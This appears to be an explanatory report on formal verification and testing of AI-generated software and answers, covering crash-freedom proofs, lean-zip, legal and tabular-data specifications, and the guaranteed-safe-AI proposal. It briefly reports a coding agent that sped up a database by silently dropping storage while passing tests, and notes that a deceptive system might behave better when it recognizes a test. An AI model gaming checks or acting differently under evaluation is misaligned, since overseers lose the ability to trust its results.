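Most programmers release software after testing it, without proving it correct. A test runs the program on one input and compares the result with the expected one. Requiring programs to pass tests leads to far fewer refusals than requiring proofs. On VERINA in 2025, o3's programs passed their tests for 72.6% of the tasks, while its proofs succeeded for 4.9%, so requiring proofs would have meant refusing nearly all the tasks. Newer provers have closed most of that gap for small programs with a given specification.

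Tests and proofs also catch different mistakes. A proof covers every permitted input but only the properties in the specification, while a test usually checks the whole output for a single input. The sorting program that returns an empty list can be proved to return an ordered list, but a simple test, such as sorting 3, 1, 2, would probably catch the error. VERINA therefore also tests specifications, partly with pairs of inputs and wrong outputs that a good specification must reject.

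Shashank's experiments give an idea of what very thorough testing misses. He checked programs against formal readings of their requirements, using between 1,441 and 3.6 million runs or calls per task, then tried to prove each result for all inputs. Of the 1,535 requirements that passed the checks, 11 (0.7%) turned out to fail, 7 on other inputs and 4 after longer sequences of calls. One faulty program accepted card numbers that began with an invisible carriage-return character.

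By contrast, the tests that the models wrote for their own programs caught none of the 33 violations in the ten tasks, because the tests contained the same choices as the code. On these small programs, having an independent source for the expected results mattered much more than using proof instead of testing.

Neither method helps with a requirement that nobody writes down. Lorica (2026) recalls, in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, a coding agent that made a database six times faster by no longer storing the data. The change passed every test, and a proof would have stopped it only if the specification had required storage.

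Lorica's main example, lean-zip, combines the two methods. It is a compression program written in Lean, with a proof that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. AI agents repeatedly rewrote the program to make it faster, and a change was accepted only if the proof still worked. The result compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, compared with 5.77 seconds for a program in Rust, though other libraries were faster. A program that returned every file unchanged would also satisfy this guarantee, so the project needs to measure size and speed as well.

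### A verified core in an unverified program

A complete program also reads files, prints results and uses memory, actions that are awkward to describe in a proof assistant. Fang and Xiong (2026), in *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, had an agent separate these parts from the pure calculations and prove theorems only about the calculations. The task was to write an interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, a family of computer processors. Within 30 minutes and without human help, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote 1,859 lines of definitions and proofs in Rocq. A separate tool converted the verified definitions into 2,848 lines of C++, which the agent linked to a layer of ordinary C++ code.

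The agent also wrote the specifications, so their quality matters as much as in the sorting example. The JALR instruction jumps to a calculated address and saves the return address. One theorem about it is that the new address is always even, which would also hold for a program that always jumped to address 0. Another specifies the exact address. A third is that memory and all other registers stay the same. Without it, an instruction could jump correctly but corrupt unrelated data.

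A second run with Dafny in place of Rocq didn't finish the proofs in 30 minutes, although Dafny had done far better in Bursuc and colleagues' tests. Fang and Xiong suggest that Rocq helped the agent by showing exactly what remained to be proved after each failed step, while Dafny's solver often timed out. That is plausible for agents that learn from many failed attempts, but one run with each system is little evidence.

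The theorems cover the Rocq definitions. Anyone who runs the interpreter also has to trust the conversion tool and the C++ layer around the core. Fang and Xiong ran the finished program on 265 AI-written tests and, over 12 hours, on 98 million automatically generated inputs. It passed every test, and none of the inputs caused a crash. A filter could label the core as verified, but testing would be the only evidence that the rest of the program is correct.

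## Crash-freedom proofs for existing software

Fang and Xiong's agent wrote a new program together with its specification, but most existing software has no specification. In October 2026, Anthropic and the start-up Theorem announced that Claude had proved a limited property of such software, that it doesn't crash. The proofs cover 239 test entry points in 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) points out that work of this kind used to take experts years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the project took a few weeks.

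Crash-freedom is a much weaker requirement than a specification of full behaviour, such as the two conditions for a sorting program. But it hardly changes from one program to the next, so nobody has to work out what each library is supposed to do.

### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

A fuzz test runs a program on a great many semi-random inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this continuously for open-source software. Each test needs an entry point, a small function that passes an input to the library. In the programming language C, it can be as short as this:

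```
int LLVMFuzzerTestOneInput(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    parse(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

Here `data` is the input, `size` is its length in bytes, and `parse` stands for the library function under test. The fuzzer typically starts from a few sample files, changes some bytes at random, and keeps the variants that reach new parts of the code. It reports any input that makes the program crash, use memory it shouldn't, or fail an assertion, which is a condition a programmer has written into the code and expects always to be true.

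A fuzzer can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Trying all of the roughly 18 quintillion eight-byte inputs at a million per second would take more than 580,000 years. Some crashes therefore survive years of fuzzing. Anthropic separately tested its models by running each one once on roughly 7,000 entry points from OSS-Fuzz projects, and even the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 found crashes in at least 150 cases.

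The theorem keeps the entry point but replaces the random inputs with a variable:

```
for every byte string d shorter than 64 MB:
    the compiled program, run on d, exits normally
```

According to EconoTimes, a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. The number of byte strings below 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so the proof needs a general argument instead of a check of each input. Like a proof that uses a loop invariant, it can give a condition on the machine's state (the contents of memory and registers, and the position of the next instruction). The condition must be true at the start, be preserved by every instruction, and rule out a crash. For example, if a loop copies bytes into a buffer with room for 100, part of the condition might be that the loop has copied fewer than 100 bytes whenever it is about to write another.

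OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that the conversion from fuzz tests to formal specifications was automatic. The entry point is already code, so there is no English request to misread, which avoids most of the translation errors that affected the filters for mathematics and company policies. The same policy applies to every program, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

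An existing fuzz test also limits what the theorem covers. The proof does not apply to library functions that the test never calls, or to settings that the test never uses.

### Why the proofs are about compiled code

Programmers write source code, and a compiler turns it into instructions for a particular kind of processor. Claude's proofs are about these instructions. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives two reasons for working at this level. First, compilers have many bugs, and a proof about the compiled program doesn't depend on the compiler being correct. Second, a proof about source code needs a mathematical model of the programming language, and each language needs its own, while all programs compiled for one kind of processor can share a single model.

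Anthropic and Theorem chose RISC-V, the processor family for which Fang and Xiong's agent wrote an interpreter. It has a much simpler instruction set than the x86 processors in most PCs and servers, so it is easier to model. The theorem also depends on several assumptions:

| Assumption | What the proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| The program runs as a single thread | Errors that arise when two threads change the same data at once |
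| The program file includes all the library code it uses (static linking) | Programs that load their libraries when they start |
| The program has a fixed amount of memory | Runs with more or less memory |
| Linux behaves as the model describes | Any other behaviour of a real Linux system |
| The processor is RISC-V and follows the model | Other processors, and faulty hardware |
| The input is smaller than 64 MB | Larger inputs |

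Few users of these libraries meet all the conditions. In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) quotes Anthropic as acknowledging that most people run them on x86 or ARM processors and link them dynamically to glibc, the usual C library on Linux. The proofs used a simpler C library called musl.

Anyone who runs the ordinary x86 version therefore has to trust a compiler. C also leaves the result of some operations undefined, so the same source code can behave safely when compiled for one processor and crash when compiled for another. The RISC-V proof is still good evidence about the x86 version, since a mistake in the source code will usually affect both, but it doesn't prove that the x86 version, which most people run, won't crash.

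Leip describes an attempt to close this gap. The security company Zellic and its partner V12 built a Lean model of x86 programs and proved a security property of one small program, from the moment Linux starts it until it exits. Even simple programs become complicated in this setting. Before a program's own code begins, glibc runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. One glibc routine for comparing text takes 316 instructions with 45 jumps on the processor that Zellic chose, while the musl version takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps.

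The x86 theorem assumes one specific processor model and no interference from outside the program. It also allows the program to crash during glibc's start-up, as long as the program behaves as specified once its own code begins. The theorem shows that proofs about ordinary x86 programs are possible, but it covers only one small program, and 123 libraries would be a much larger task.

Both projects rely on models that people have to trust. If the model of Linux is wrong about how the system responds to memory requests, a program could crash in practice despite a valid proof. Such an error is a kind of unfaithful specification. In a filter for mathematics, a bad translation usually undermines one answer, but a bad model of Linux could undermine all 239 proofs. The model can also be reused in every later proof, so its developers can justify checking it far more carefully than anyone would check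 a single translation.

### The size of the proofs

According to OpenNET, the proofs contain about 180 million lines of code for the proof assistant Rocq, or roughly 750,000 per entry point. They are this long partly because they work through individual machine instructions. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program with 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. With static linking, those instructions also include the parts of the C library that the program uses.

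Keles puts the total at a billion lines, which may include failed attempts. By either figure, the proofs are too long for anyone to read, but Rocq's kernel checks them, so people only need to read the theorem and the models of the processor and of Linux, which are much shorter.

### How a failed proof can lead to a repair

If a program crashes only on files that begin with one particular sequence of eight bytes, a fuzzer that picks bytes purely at random will almost certainly never find the bug. But a sound proof checker will reject any attempted proof that the program never crashes, because that claim is false.

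### How a failed proof can lead to a repair

In the filters for mathematics, a wrong answer with a faithful statement leads to a refusal. With software, the program can be changed instead.

Suppose a parser, a program that reads structured data, takes a number from the first byte of a file and then copies that many bytes into a 100-byte buffer. To prove that this is safe, Claude has to show that the number is at most 100. It can't, because a byte can be as large as 255 and nothing in the program rules out values over 100. The missing step shows where the problem is, and a file whose first byte is over 100 will overflow the buffer if it contains enough data. Claude can add a line that rejects such files and then finish the proof.

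OpenNET reports that Claude found and repaired hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. One was a security flaw in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the program write past the end of a buffer.

A proof can get stuck because the program has a bug, because Claude chose too weak a condition, or just because the argument is long. If the program crashes when run on a suspicious input, that confirms the bug. Keles similarly argues for testing on the grounds that a person can confirm a bug report by reproducing one failure, while a claim of formal verification covers every input and requires trust in all the definitions behind it.

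Repairs raise coverage without relaxing the theorem, much as a chatbot's answer could pass Amazon's ARc after a rewrite. But the crash-freedom theorem doesn't guarantee that the repaired program still works as intended. A patch that made the parser reject every file would also prevent the overflow, and the proof would be easy. Someone therefore has to review each patch or run the library's other tests on it. The proof applies only to the repaired version, so users don't benefit until the library's maintainers adopt and release the patch.

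### Why there is no refusal rate

The refusal rate depends on how many entry points Claude attempted without finding a proof. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing specifications for the targets Claude could not prove, but gives no count. The refusal rate would be 20% if Claude attempted 300 entry points in total, and 76% if it attempted 1,000.

The 239 proved entry points are about 3.4% of the roughly 7,000 OSS-Fuzz entry points that Anthropic has used to test its models. That percentage can't be taken as a success rate, because Claude may never have attempted most of the others. If the researchers picked small or simple libraries first, Claude would also be less likely to succeed on the rest.

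EconoTimes distinguishes proofs for targets that needed no changes from the rest of the work, so some of the 239 proofs may be for programs that were repaired first. A filter that had to accept or refuse each library as it stood would have refused those programs. A useful report would separately count the entry points proved without changes, those proved after a repair, and those left unproved.

### Programs that run smoothly and give wrong results

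A theorem that a program never crashes can be true even if the program gives wrong results. A password checker that accepts every password can run on every input without crashing, and so can a calculator that adds when it should subtract or a parser that returns an empty result for every file.

Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) defines logic bugs as behaviour that conflicts with the implicit rules for how a program should work. They rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. A fuzzer can detect a crash in any program, but it can't detect a wrong result without the correct one to compare it with. Turning the fuzz test into a theorem extends it to all inputs below 64 MB but doesn't specify the correct results.

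The theorem becomes stronger if the fuzz test contains a useful assertion. A test for a compression library might compress the input, decompress the result and assert that it equals the original. The assertion would fail if the library corrupted the data, so the proof would have to rule out corruption for every input. How much a crash-freedom proof establishes depends partly on which assertions someone put in the test, perhaps years earlier.

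Anthropic and Theorem also tried fuller specifications on a smaller scale. According to OpenNET, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a widely used compression library, follows the published standard for the zlib format. Many programs that never crash but produce unusable files would not meet this specification.

Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python and proved that it follows a formal specification of how Python should behave. To check that specification, the researchers compared the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, which supplied the expected results for more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The results matched for 99.95% of the programs and differed for about 850. OpenNET describes the differences as known edge cases. Some may come from errors in the specification, which a proof based on it could not reveal.

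Keles recommends replacing the phrase "formally verified software" with the name of the verified property. By that standard, each library in the main project has a proof that it doesn't crash when a particular test passes it an input below 64 MB, under the stated assumptions. A filter that labeled the library only "verified" would invite users to assume much more. Keles thinks such labels were safer when proofs took years, because researchers staked their reputations on proving something worthwhile and others then examined the work. Bugs still turned up in those systems.

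### Faults around lean-zip

The compression program lean-zip has a specification that covers the result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post from 2026, quotes one of its main theorems, which in simplified form is:

```
for all data smaller than 1 GB and every compression level:
    decompress(compress(data, level)) = data
```

A program that lost a single byte would fail this condition, even if it never crashed. But the theorem covers decompression only for files that lean-zip compressed. A file from the internet may come from another program or from an attacker. A crash-freedom theorem is useful for those inputs, so neither theorem replaces the other.

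The blogger gave a Claude agent a weekend to find bugs in lean-zip. He removed the theorems and documentation so that the agent wouldn't learn the code had proofs and be discouraged. Claude set up 16 fuzzers, which ran the program about 105 million times in 19 hours. The agent found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Lean's language rules already prevent many memory errors, and Claude credited them in its assessment, so the theorem about restoring data is probably not the main reason for this result.

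Claude found two faults outside the proofs. The first was in lean-zip's ZIP archive reader, which had no theorems. A ZIP file includes a figure for the size of its compressed data, and the program reserved that much memory without checking the figure against the file's actual size. A 156-byte file with a figure of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) could make the program run out of memory and crash.

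The second fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n bytes, because it needs 24 for its own records. The largest number that fits in 64 bits is 2⁶⁴ − 1, and larger results start again from zero:

```
24 + (2^64 − 1) = 2^64 + 23, which becomes 23
```

For the largest possible n, the runtime therefore reserved 23 bytes and then let the program read much more data into that space. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and the developers had a fix under review when the post appeared. The fault is in Lean's runtime, not in the logical rules the kernel uses to check proofs.

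The post compares these results with a 2011 study of CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof. Yang and colleagues tested the compiler with randomly generated programs and found bugs in the part the proof left out, but none in the optimization steps it covered.

Trying to prove that the compiled program never crashes could in principle have exposed both faults in lean-zip. With static linking, the program file would include the archive reader and the runtime, so a proof covering every possible ZIP file would have failed at the oversized memory request and at the faulty addition. Such a proof would have to cover far more code than lean-zip's own theorems do, and it still wouldn't show that a compressed file can be restored.

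## Which questions can be given a formal specification

Anthropic could use the same theorem for 123 libraries because "never crashes" means much the same thing for every program. Most questions that people ask an AI model come with no ready-made specification. Three tests help to predict whether somebody could write one:

- **Definitions:** the terms in the question already have formal definitions. "Prime number" has one, and "good neighbour" doesn't.
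- **Premises:** the answer follows from premises that someone can state. The tax on a given income follows from the tax code, but tomorrow's share price doesn't follow from anything people can write down today.
- **Property:** someone can write down the property that people care about. For a program that sorts numbers this takes two lines. For a web browser, nobody can list everything it should do.

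Many questions can be formally specified only in part. A proof can cover that part, and a filter has to indicate what the proof leaves unverified.

| Kind of question | What a proof would establish | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The theorem follows from the axioms | Whether it is the theorem that people wanted |
| Program with a reference implementation | The new program gives the same results as the old one | Mistakes in the old program |
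| Hardware | The chip's design follows its instruction set | Physical faults, and secrets that leak through timing |
| Access permissions | Which requests the rules allow | Whether anyone meant to allow them |
| Tax and benefit rules | The result follows from the encoded rules and the stated facts | Whether the facts are true, and what vague words mean |
| Medical-device requirements | The software responds to its readings as required | Whether the readings are right and the limits safe |
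| Empirical claims | The conclusion follows from the recorded data | Whether the data are true |
| Taste or harm | The answer meets some substitute definition | Whether the work is good or the advice harmful |

### Mathematics, programs and hardware

Mathematics passes all three tests, except in fields where Mathlib still lacks the definitions.

A program is easiest to specify formally when an older program can serve as its specification. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives the example of an AI model that translates C programs into Rust, where the new program must be equivalent to the old one and free of certain security flaws. These requirements can conflict. If the C program writes past the end of a buffer on some input, an exact translation would do the same, so someone must exclude that input or decide what should happen instead.

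Some programming languages lack adequate formal definitions. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* gives the example of COBOL, an old language that banks and governments still use. Each vendor added its own extensions, so each version needs its own formal definition. Researchers tried to write one in the 1990s and said it applied to only 40% of COBOL. For programs that run several processes at once, researchers also lack good ways to state the properties they want to prove. According to the same essay, this is why the multi-core version of seL4, an operating-system kernel known for its correctness proof, remains unverified.

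For hardware, the instruction set serves as the specification, since it defines what each instruction must do. Trying to prove a design correct against it would have exposed the division bug in Intel's 1994 Pentium processor, but not Spectre, a group of attacks published in 2018. The processors affected by Spectre gave correct results but leaked secrets through how long operations took, and instruction sets normally don't specify timing. A proof also assumes that the physical chip behaves like the design. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware.

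### Access permissions and medical devices

Cloud companies let customers write rules about who may read or change their data. These rules have an exact meaning, which Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, state for Amazon's cloud:

```
a request succeeds  =  at least one rule allows it, and no rule denies it
```

A solver can therefore decide whether two sets of rules allow the same requests. The property test is the difficult part. When Dow Jones and Verizon exposed customer data, their systems were following the rules exactly, but the administrators had misunderstood what the rules allowed.

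Vatsa and colleagues argue that language models can't close this gap. If an administrator gives a complete and unambiguous description, existing tools can turn it into rules without a language model. If the description is ambiguous, there is nothing to check the model's version against. They call this the Verifiable Synthesis Paradox, but the argument is too strong, because people who can't write a complete description may still notice a mistake in the rules. Their own tool relies on this. It calculates exactly which requests the rules allow, has a language model simplify the result, and rejects the simplification if it strays too far from the original. In a user study, the tool raised accuracy from 39% to 93% on the hardest part of reviewing a rule change.

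Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, studied 64 safety requirements for a dialysis machine. Such requirements often have a simple form. In their example, an alarm must go off if more than 400 mL has flowed in during a bolus (a quick extra dose of fluid). A proof could show that the software triggers the alarm whenever its reading exceeds 400 mL, but not that the sensor works, that 400 mL is a safe limit for the patient, or that anybody hears the alarm.

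A language model translated each of the 64 requirements several times, and for 12 of them the translations differed in meaning because the wording was ambiguous. For example, one requirement didn't make clear whether a temperature range of 33 to 40 °C included its endpoints, which is the kind of question engineers can settle.

A deeper problem arose because the solver treated all the requirements as true at once. One requirement is that the conductivity of the dialysis fluid stays between 12.5 and 16.0 mS/cm, and another covers what happens when it leaves the permitted range. The solver reported the second as redundant because the conductivity can never leave the range if the first holds. In a hospital, the second requirement matters because the first can fail. Hall and Eiers use such reports to prompt human review. More generally, a proof that takes a requirement about a machine's behavior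 as a premise may not apply when something breaks, because the requirement is not evidence that the machine will meet it.

### Law

Much of tax and benefit law is a calculation written in prose. Section 121 of the US tax code, for example, lets people who sell their home exclude up to $250,000 of the profit from their income. They must have owned the home and used it as their principal residence for at least two of the previous five years. Married couples who meet further conditions can exclude up to $500,000.

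Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko used this section as a test case for Catala, a programming language for statutes that they presented in 2021. A lawyer and a programmer go through the text together and write the code for each passage beside it. Statutes often state a general rule first and the exceptions much later, and Catala lets the code keep this structure. In simplified form:

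```
definition exclusion_limit equals $250,000

exception definition exclusion_limit
  under condition joint_return_conditions_met
  consequence equals $500,000
```

An exception overrides the general rule whenever the exception's condition holds. If two exceptions apply and neither has priority, the program reports a conflict. Amazon's ARc got an airline's refund rules wrong because it encoded a rule and its exception as two rules of equal rank. Merigoux and colleagues also translated the French rules on family benefits, and found a bug in the official software while doing so.

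Section 121 also lets people who sell too early exclude part of the profit if they had to move because of work, health or "unforeseen circumstances", a phrase that is hard to specify formally. A program can calculate the tax once someone has decided whether the circumstances were unforeseen, but the statute contains no formula for deciding that. The word "reasonable" in a contract or a negligence case presents the same difficulty. Lawmakers often choose such words so that courts can deal with situations that nobody thought to list.

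When an answer depends on a disputed term, a filter can release a conditional answer, such as "If the notice was reasonable, the contract has ended." The proof covers everything except the disputed term, so the reader can see what is in dispute. If an AI model decides what is reasonable and the filter then labels the whole answer "verified", the reader can't see that the answer depends on the model's judgment. Replacing "reasonable notice" with "30 days' notice" would make the question fully formal, but it would also change the legal standard being applied.

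Even where the rules are precise, the result depends on exactly what the solver checks. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla, 2026) examines the letters in which California counties explain decisions about food aid. A language model encodes the state's eligibility rules, and a solver tests whether the rules, the applicant's circumstances and the county's explanation can all be true at once. The study uses 50 cases from public records of appeals.

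If the solver finds a contradiction, the explanation doesn't justify the decision, but the decision may still be right. For example, a county might wrongly tell a family that its income is too high when the family is ineligible for another reason. Finding no contradiction shows only that the explanation is consistent with the rules, which ARc would label Satisfiable. A strict filter would need a proof that the decision follows from the rules and the facts, and it would still need a source for the facts.

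### Empirical claims

No proof can derive the population of Brazil from the axioms of logic, so a question about the world passes the premises test only if someone supplies data. Ren (2026), in *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning*, describes EG-VAR, a system that takes its premises from tables. Suppose a user asks which US state in a table has the highest rate of new HIV infections. EG-VAR works in four steps:

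1. A language model translates the question into a Lean statement that calls for an answer together with evidence for it.
2. The model requests lookups in the table. An ordinary program carries them out and records the results, for example that the row with the highest rate has "alabama" in the state column.
3. A rule prepared in advance for that table, called a lift, connects the entry to a claim about the world, namely that Alabama has the highest rate.
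4. The model writes a proof from the recorded results and the lifts, and Lean checks it.

If Lean accepts the proof, EG-VAR releases the answer. If the model runs out of steps first, EG-VAR abstains and keeps a record of the lookups, the attempted proofs and Lean's output. An auditor can tell from this record whether the table lacked the data, no lift covered the question, or the model failed to find a proof.

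A filter for mathematics rejects proofs that add their own axioms. EG-VAR has to allow some, since each recorded lookup and each lift enters the proof as an axiom. To limit the risk, it never lets the language model add axioms. A separate script can list what a finished proof assumes, so anyone can check the evidence without running the model again. The guarantee doesn't cover a mistranslated question, a wrong lift or false data in the table.

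Ren tested EG-VAR on 120 questions from TableBench, a collection of questions about tables. EG-VAR got all 120 right when it received formal statements prepared in advance. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model it uses, got 114 right with the same tools but no proofs. The next table shows the results when the language model had to translate the questions into formal statements itself.

| Outcome | Sonnet | Opus |
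|---|---|---|
| Correct | 101 | 105 |
| Question mistranslated | 4 | 2 |
| Question ambiguous | 5 | 5 |
| Mistake in the benchmark's own answer | 2 | 2 |
| No answer | 8 | 6 |

If EG-VAR released an answer in every row but the last, its coverage was 93% with Sonnet and 95% with Opus. Mistranslations alone would then make 3.6% and 1.8% of the released answers wrong. Compared with Sonnet using the tools without proofs, EG-VAR made two fewer errors but refused eight questions, which is worthwhile only if an error is more than four times as bad as a refusal. If the five ambiguous questions also count as errors, EG-VAR did worse on both errors and refusals, even though Ren's AI pipeline had selected the questions to be unambiguous.

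Proofs helped more when the data contradicted what the model had learned. Ren altered some tables, for instance by lowering Mont Blanc to 4,500 metres so that Monte Rosa, at 4,634 metres, was higher. On 20 questions about such small changes, Sonnet followed the table 10 times without tools and 18 times with them. EG-VAR, again with prepared formal statements, followed it all 20 times.

Users usually want a model to follow the table, because a table can be newer and more accurate than the model's memory. But the real Mont Blanc is over 4,800 metres high, so an answer that Monte Rosa is higher would be false despite having a valid proof, and a model that ignored the table would be right. An accurate label for EG-VAR's answers would be "follows from this table". Ren proposes downgrading an answer from "verified" to "supported" when two sources disagree, which would catch some false data but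 not an error that both sources share.

### Taste and harm

The question of whether a poem is good fails all three tests. A filter could prove that the poem has fourteen lines and a particular rhyme scheme, but a bad poem can have both.

Harm is harder to specify because it depends partly on facts. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on who follows it and what happens afterwards, so a definition would need a very detailed model of the world. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot "believes" to be harmful would require a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network. People also disagree about whether someone has been harmed.

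A filter could use a substitute measure of harm, such as whether an answer recommends more than the maximum dose on a medicine's label. Compliance with this rule is easy to specify and prove, but the rule would block a specialist's correct advice to exceed the dose and allow a dangerous combination of two drugs at normal doses. Dalrymple and colleagues also warn of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working once it becomes a target. A substitute may track harm well in ordinary conversations but fail when a capable system searches for any answer that will pass.

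### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, nevertheless want guarantees about what AI systems do to the world. A "guaranteed safe" system in their sense depends on three things:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and how uncertain that description is.
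- A **safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- A **verifier** proves that the system, or a particular output, meets the specification according to the world model. If it can't, it may instead put an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

An answer filter already has a specification and a verifier. The proposal adds a world model because without one, a specification can restrict a system's outputs but not their consequences.

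The argument for the proposal begins with the weakness of testing. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. Test results also apply to real use only if it resembles the test, and a deceptive system might recognize a test and behave better during it. In other fields, theory has made a large difference. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the rate is now below 0.4% per decade. They conclude that developers of sufficiently dangerous AI should have to demonstrate its safety, as makers of aircraft and nuclear plants do.

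The main objection is that the physical world and "harm" are too complicated to specify. The proposal's specification for translating code is fairly precise, but its specification for a medical system is to "precisely diagnose diseases" and recommend effective treatment, with a model of the human body as the world model. These goals are sensible in English, but they are far from a formal statement that a verifier could use.

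Small errors in a world model also add up. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan with a safety proof covering n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

```
(1 − ε)^n
```

With an error rate of 0.1% per step, the guaranteed chance of no errors falls to 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000. Keeping it at 99% for 1,000 steps requires an error rate of about 0.001% per step.

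Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model can include its own uncertainty, so a poor model leads to a weak guarantee rather than a false one. The model can also allow for a range of human behaviour instead of predicting exactly what people will do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe across the whole range. This is reasonable, but it leads to more refusals. If the model allows for a pedestrian stepping into the road at any moment, a car passing close by may have no provably safe speed above a crawl.

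They also argue that an AI system could be a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, and that sufficiently accurate world models must then be possible. That doesn't quite follow, because a system acting in the world needs only one plan that works and can adjust it as it sees what happens, while a proof made in advance has to cover everything the model allows to happen. The system's knowledge may also be held in a neural network that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that it may be impossible to make a model of human behaviour both accurate and understandable.

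They also reply, more convincingly, that every method of making AI safe relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model makes these explicit. Engineers can then inspect the assumptions and monitor whether they hold while the system runs. The assumptions may still be false, but engineers can find mistakes more easily when the assumptions are written down.

On harm, Dalrymple and colleagues point out that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal account of what a system should aim for. AI models could help by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them differ, as FCP does for programs. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest narrower goals for the near term, such as a computer that nobody can log in to without the right credentials, or a DNA synthesizer that can't produce certain pathogens. A proof would show that the synthesizer never makes a sequence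 on a given list, but biologists would still have to decide what belongs on the list. Specifications like these look achievable, but for harm in general, the paper points to theoretical definitions and concedes that the concept is hard to formalize.

### The UK's Safeguarded AI programme

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on its Safeguarded AI programme, which David Dalrymple originally led. The first plan, from early 2024, was to show that advanced AI could work in critical industries under mathematical safety guarantees, and so build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers".

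The programme has since changed course. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that Dalrymple cancelled a funding round for specialized AI models because he had come to expect that general models would soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. ARIA redirected the round's £18 million to tools for writing and checking formal models and proofs. It then dropped a planned call for projects that would apply AI to physical systems, and made cybersecurity the programme's main application. ARIA's programme page, *Safeguarded AI*, says that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

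Nora Ammann has taken over as director, and Dalrymple is now a technical advisor. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann judges that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027. ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that by September 2026 it was taking applications for cybersecurity projects on a rolling basis, and that some of its theory projects had closed while others continued. One possible demonstration, which Dalrymple favoured in 2025, is a verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

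ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, so they are not evidence that modelling the physical world is impossible. But they mean that the most ambitious part of the proposal still lacks a large-scale test, and that the first demonstrations will come from software, where definitions and premises are easiest to supply. Ammann still hopes to extend the work to energy grids, medical devices and clinical trials. For scientific models of climate or epidemics, she writes that verification may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness, in which case a verified climate model could still predict the wrong temperature.

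## What a specification costs to write and check

A formal specification may be possible to write but not worth the expense. Somebody has to write it, check that it matches what people meant, prove that the answer or program meets it, and update both specification and proof when the software or policy changes. When people wrote the proofs, proving cost far more than the rest. As AI models take over that work, deciding what to specify accounts for a growing share of the cost.

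### Before AI: the seL4 kernel

The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel, recorded how much effort each part took. An operating-system kernel is the central program that controls other programs' access to the processor and memory. In 2009, the developers finished an Isabelle proof that seL4's C code meets its specification.

They described the kernel at three levels of detail. The abstract specification defines what each operation does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run. The executable specification, which they generated from a prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the algorithms and data structures, such as a queue for each priority level. The third level is the C code. They proved that the executable specification conforms to the abstract one and, separately, that the C code conforms to the executable one.

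| Part of the project | Size in lines | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Design and Haskell prototype | 5,700 | 2.0 |
| C code | 8,700 | 0.2 |
| Abstract specification | 4,900 | 0.3 |
| Executable specification | 13,000 | 0.2 |
| Proof from abstract to executable | 110,000 | 8 |
| Proof from executable to C | 55,000 | 3 |
| Reusable proof tools and libraries | – | 9 |

The total is 22.7 person-years. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, gives a rounder figure of 25 and notes that the proof covers 7,500 lines of the C code but not the start-up code. The developers expected that verifying a similar kernel with the tools in place would take about 6 person-years.

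The abstract specification took four months of work and the two proofs took 11 years. But the specification still contained mistakes. Work on the first proof led to about 300 changes in the abstract specification and 200 in the executable one. About half of these corrected errors in the design or the algorithms, and the others made the proof easier. Four months is therefore an underestimate, because much of the work of checking the specification was counted as work on the proofs.

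A failed proof can reveal only a disagreement between the abstract specification and the prototype. If both had reflected the same misunderstanding, the proof would have succeeded anyway.

### Why cheap proofs move the bottleneck

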